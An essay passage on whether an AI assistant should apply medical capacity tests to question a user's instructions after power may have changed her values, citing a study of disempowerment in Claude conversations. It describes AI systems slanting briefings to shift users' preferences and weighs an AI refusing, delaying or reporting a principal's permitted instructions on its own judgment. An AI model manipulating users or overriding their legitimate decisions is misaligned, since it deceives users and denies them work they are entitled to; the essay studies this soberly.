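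An AI trained to maximise her future satisfaction could also turn her into the new Ruth, which would raise the best score it can get from 8 to 9. It would therefore have a reason to write slanted briefings even if nobody had asked it to. The paper shows that common training methods resemble objectives that reward an AI for influencing people's preferences in this way, or for keeping those preferences fixed.

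### Signs of distortion in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for evidence that it was already distorting what people believe, value or do. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

In one study of AI conversations, researchers called a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentic or her actions don't fit her values. Because a chat rarely shows what someone's authentic values are, they mostly measured the potential for distortion. One model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On the scale for value judgments, the rating is "none" if the AI helps the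 user clarify her own values, "moderate" if the AI becomes the arbiter of right and wrong, and "severe" if the user systematically hands over her moral judgment.

| What the AI might distort | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

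Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software. In the conversations that raised concern about value judgments, users nearly always asked for the verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong". The AI called their partners toxic or narcissistic and told them to leave, and users rarely disagreed.

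The severe rates may be less precise than they look. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so that still allows a good deal of error. A rate of 0.076 per cent is about 1,140 conversations. If the model had wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of those would be mistakes.

The lack of confirmed value distortion is also weak evidence that none happened. Sharma and colleagues could detect it only if a user recognised the harm and said so in the same conversation. Someone whose values had changed would probably be content with the result. The method might also miss Ruth completely, because she never asked the AI for a moral verdict and the AI only chose what went into her briefings.

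Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Training a model on such ratings may teach it to distort people's judgment more. The researchers also found that a model trained to recognise helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes rated the more disempowering ones higher.

### Presuming that a person can decide

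Medicine presumes that adults can decide for themselves, partly because most of them can. Schwan's *Ditching decision-making capacity* cites a meta-analysis in which 2.8 per cent of healthy elderly adults lacked capacity, compared with 26 per cent of medical inpatients and 68 per cent of people with learning disabilities. Nobody seems to have comparable figures for people who have recently gained power, so an AI would have to presume that Ruth can decide for herself, without knowing how often that presumption is wrong.

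Developers already ask their models to start from a similar presumption. In *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour it wants from Claude, Anthropic asks the model to treat users as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* lists respect for users' freedom among the things the Spec defines, and *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions a part about balancing users' autonomy with precautions against harm and abuse.

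In the constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude to care about people's "deep interests and intentions" and warns it against simply pleasing them. That gives an AI some reason to look beyond Ruth's instruction, but she and the AI could disagree about what her deep interests are. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, but it makes exceptions where errors would be severe, where an AI's judgment may not be reliable enough, or where people could exploit the AI's flexibility. All these concerns seem to apply to an AI that overrules someone because of her values, so by Anthropic's own reasoning such an AI should probably follow a fixed procedure.

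### A reason to doubt

Doctors assess a patient's capacity when they have reason to doubt it. Psychiatrists also check a patient's account against their own observations, what relatives report, the usual course of the illness and what she stands to gain, as Tahseen explains in *When AI Colludes* (2026). A patient who faces detention, for example, may play down her symptoms. Psychiatrists use the term "collusion" for accepting an unreliable account without such checks, and they treat it as an error even when the patient is honest.

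Tahseen, a psychiatrist, argues that an AI does something similar when training rewards it for agreeing with people and nothing checks whether what they say is reliable. The comparison is limited, as Tahseen acknowledges, because an AI has no intentions towards a patient and no professional duty to a particular person. But it suggests that Ruth's AI could already check what she says against its records of every consultation. If Ruth says the staff object to everything, and the records show that they accepted 14 of 20 plans, the AI can tell her so. Her instruction might rest on a false belief, which the AI can correct without judging her values.

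The AI also needs a rule for when to check. Some doctors are more likely to doubt patients who disagree with them, and an AI that questioned only the instructions it disagreed with would make the same mistake. A better trigger would be an event that anyone can observe, such as a person removing a limit she set on herself before she gained power. That wouldn't show that her values are distorted, but it would be a fair reason to ask.

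*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of people whose moral preferences shifted over time, distinguishes changes an AI should follow from changes it might ignore. Someone's later decisions are probably the better guide if she is still working out what she thinks, but her earlier ones may be better if she has stopped considering all the information in front of her. The second case is close to the test in English law of whether a person can use or weigh information. According to the study, though, an AI has to understand what caused a change, and Ruth's instruction alone doesn't show that.

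### Support before any test

English law requires that a person be given all practicable help to make a decision before anyone concludes that she can't. An AI may be better at this step than at any other. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026) examines how generative AI can help people with cognitive impairment take part in decisions. Some features make information easier to understand and keep the user thinking about it, without making the choice for her. One participant trusted a system more because it declined to give a definite answer and suggested seeing a doctor. But participants didn't always think such limits were well judged, so a cautious AI can also hinder the user.

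Ruth's AI could show her the reasons she gave for the rule, list the plans that changed after consultation and ask what has gone wrong since. It could suggest shortening the consultation from two weeks to one. She might accept that or explain a problem the AI hadn't known about.

An AI giving this kind of help can also steer her, because it decides which plans to show her first and how to describe them. If its earlier briefings helped change her mind, another briefing from the same AI is a poor remedy. The staff representatives could instead write their own account for her, and the AI could pass it on unedited.

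### Testing a single decision

In *Safeguarding Autonomy*, Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona (2025) use the four abilities to examine how machine learning affects people's decisions, and whether it leaves them well informed and free to choose. They mention that other writers want to add emotions, values and authenticity, but consider the four abilities sufficient for their purpose. The four abilities are less useful for Ruth's AI, because Ruth has all of them whichever explanation of her instruction is true.

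Consistency might be a useful extra check. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that the judgments people give when they help train AI often don't express any real preference, and that a person's consistency can show how strong a preference is. Ruth's AI could ask her again next week in different words. It could also ask whether she would want the rule if she worked at the company and someone else controlled it. If she said yes, the AI could point out that her instruction conflicts with something she still believes.

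If she gave the same answer every time, the AI could tell that she meant it, but not whether power had changed her. Anna, for example, has been consistent for ten years, and her doctors still doubt her values.

The rule that capacity is specific to a decision would be much easier for an AI to adopt. An AI with doubts about Ruth's view of consultation has no reason to question her instructions about budgets or suppliers. It should limit its doubt to one instruction on one occasion.

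### The missing diagnosis

English law counts an inability to decide as incapacity only if an impairment of the mind or brain causes it. Ruth has no such impairment, so a doctor could not find that she lacks capacity.

An AI could use a different list of causes, with manipulation, sudden power and its own influence in place of mental disorder. Of these, manipulation is the easiest to defend including. If a competitor's AI had sent Ruth hundreds of invented complaints about the staff representatives, there might be records of it, and most people would agree that her change of mind was suspect.

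It is much harder to tell whether power has changed a person's values or revealed them. Dai writes that power "corrupts (or reveals)", because people may discover what they always wanted once nobody can stop them. If power only revealed Ruth's values, an AI that kept the old rule would be protecting values that were never really hers. The same problem arises with the real self in anorexia, but there is less evidence about power. Psychiatrists can follow patients who gain weight and see whether their values change back. Researchers could interview people who have given up power about how it affected them, but those who gave it up willingly might be the ones it had affected least.

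An AI could also reason in a circle. It might take Ruth's wish to drop the rule as evidence that power had corrupted her, and then discount the wish because power had corrupted her. A psychiatrist makes the same mistake if his only evidence that Anna's value is pathological is the value itself.

### Thresholds for different responses

A capacity finding has to be yes or no, and English judges make it on the balance of probabilities. There is no measured error rate on which to base a threshold for an AI, because the published tests of language models used written cases in which people had already recorded the main findings.

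But an AI has more than two options, and it can set a different threshold for each. Asking Ruth whether she is sure takes a minute of her time, so a slight doubt is enough to justify it. Waiting three days before deleting the rule is a greater inconvenience, and telling the board without her permission could make her stop trusting the AI altogether. Doctors also have milder options, such as asking again the next day, but someone as thin as Anna may not have much time, whereas a plan to close an office can usually wait a few days.

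If the AI asked Ruth to confirm 40 instructions a day, she would stop reading the questions and approve everything. It would have to ask only about the few decisions where a mistake would be serious and hard to undo.

### Who decides, and who checks

When a patient lacks capacity, the law specifies who decides for her, and a judge can settle disputes. Ruth's AI has no such person to turn to unless her company provides one. The board would be the natural choice, although Ruth may have appointed all its members.

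The constitution ranks Claude's principals, who are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the people who use those products. It also distinguishes doing whatever a user says from supporting human oversight, which means not undermining people with the proper authority to check an AI, for example when they tell it to stop. On a natural reading, Ruth's AI could decline to announce redundancies without consultation, but it shouldn't prevent her from switching it off or sending the letters herself.

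An AI's mistake is less serious than a doctor's in one respect, because Ruth can use another assistant, while Anna can't leave a locked ward to get a second opinion. The difference would shrink if most of the company's work went through the AI, because its refusal would then be close to a veto.

A decision about capacity also has to be open to review. An AI could easily record its reasons and set a date to review the rule. Moor's order about Patricia had no such date. But there is no independent person with the authority and time to do the reviewing. Sharma and colleagues estimate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user, and no tribunal could hear even a small fraction of those.

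Reviewers might also be reluctant to disagree with the AI. *Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence in medical decision making* raises the question of when a doctor should override a model that has performed well before. It adds that such models can repeat or magnify existing biases in capacity assessments, and that a clinician may not be able to see what effect wrong information had on the result.

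### What each view implies for Ruth

The theories and tests that psychiatrists, lawyers and philosophers apply to patients like Anna can also be applied to Ruth.

| View | Verdict on her instruction |
|---|---|
| The four abilities test | Follow it, because she has all four abilities |
| Tan and colleagues' pathological values | Follow it, because no mental disorder produced her new value |
| A true self | Unclear, because power may have changed her or revealed her |
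| Endorsement | Follow it if she approves of how she has changed |
| Coherence with lasting values | Question it, because she supported consultation for 15 years |
| History | Follow it if she learned from experience; question it if power or the AI changed her without her noticing |
| Ahlin Marceta's rule | No verdict, because it covers only people with a medical condition |
| The ability to value | Follow it, because she can reach her values, reason with them and act on the result |
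| Hawkins's welfare test | Follow it, because she has no condition known to cause serious mistakes about one's own good |
| The UN Committee | Offer her support, then follow it |
| Szmukler's will and preferences | Question it if consultation is still one of her deepest commitments |
| English capacity law | Follow it, because nothing is wrong with her mind or brain |

Under most of the views, the AI should do what Ruth says. She passes the capacity-based tests mainly because she is healthy, so they don't address the worry about what power does to healthy people. The coherence account and Szmukler's give the AI some reason to question her, but they could also hold her to a view she had good reason to give up. For example, under the coherence account, the AI should also question her if she had opposed consultation for 15 years and then introduced it after taking control.

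The views also leave out the strongest objection to Ruth's instruction, that it would harm other people. Anna's refusal mainly affects Anna, but if Ruth drops the rule, her staff lose their chance to be heard before they lose their jobs. An AI can raise that objection without deciding whether Ruth's values are authentic, since a healthy person with authentic values could also treat her staff unfairly. Limits on what an AI will help anyone do to other people may be a better way to handle much of what worries Dai about power.

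Like a patient who signs a self-binding directive, Ruth could also have specified when she wrote the rule that the AI should drop it only after 90 days' notice, or only if the staff representatives agreed. The AI would then have her own instruction for what to do if she changed her mind, and wouldn't need a theory of how power affects people. But she would have to write that instruction while she still wanted the limit, and someone already sure of her own judgment probably wouldn't bother.

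### The case for borrowing from medicine

Decades of use have shown many of the ways capacity assessments go wrong, and some of those lessons apply to an AI whether or not the tests themselves do. For example, English assessors should ask whether a person can make the decision before they look for what might be causing an inability. An AI that started from Ruth's gain in power would already be inclined to think she was corrupt. If it first checked her reasons against the records, it would be more likely to notice that she was right about the rule.

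Doctors also have many ways to respond to a patient's decision without overriding it. They explain again, come back the next day, call in a colleague or wait to see whether the patient's view is stable. Ruth's AI could use versions of all of these with existing technology. For example, it could ask her to confirm the instruction after a week and suggest one last consultation on the plan she cares about most. She might change her mind if she had been impatient after a bad meeting, and the wait would delay her by only a week if she still wanted to drop the rule.

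These responses help even when nobody can say whether a value is distorted. A delay gives a passing mood time to fade, and a second opinion may catch an error in the AI's briefings. They would do little about a change that had already settled, but they would give Ruth a chance to notice it herself, and she has a better right than her AI to judge it.

### The case against

The main test an AI would borrow is designed to exclude values. An AI that applied it faithfully would approve Ruth's instruction even if a competitor had manipulated her into giving it, as long as the manipulation hadn't left her with false beliefs. If developers added a test of values, they would be using the part of capacity assessment that psychiatrists disagree about most.

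If Hass is right that no assessor can keep values out of the judgment, the AI's assessment of Ruth would also depend partly on values its developer trained into it. Sharma and colleagues consider this a danger, arguing that people have to discover their values for themselves and that even a well-meaning AI disempowers a user if it substitutes its own judgment for hers. An AI that tried to protect Ruth from distortion could therefore also cause it.

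The AI would also have a conflict of interest, because its own briefings may have caused Ruth's change of mind, and it would be judging whether they had. Hospitals can at least ask a psychiatrist from outside the team that proposed the treatment to assess the patient. A second copy of the same model wouldn't provide that independence, because it would probably make the same mistakes.

An AI's speed and scale make all of this worse. A doctor who decides that Anna lacks capacity has to write down why, arrange the tube and find nurses willing to insert it, and any nurse she asks might object. An AI could judge and act within a second, before anyone could object. If the same model worked for thousands of company heads, a flaw in how it recognised corruption would affect all of them at once.

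Someone could also exploit the safeguard. If Ruth's AI hesitated whenever it detected signs that her values had changed, a rival could slow her down by faking those signs. He could send the staff representatives a forged memo in which she called them a nuisance, and wait for them to pass it on to the AI. A psychiatrist can interview a patient alone and check who supplied the information about her, but Ruth's AI may have only documents that other people could have written.
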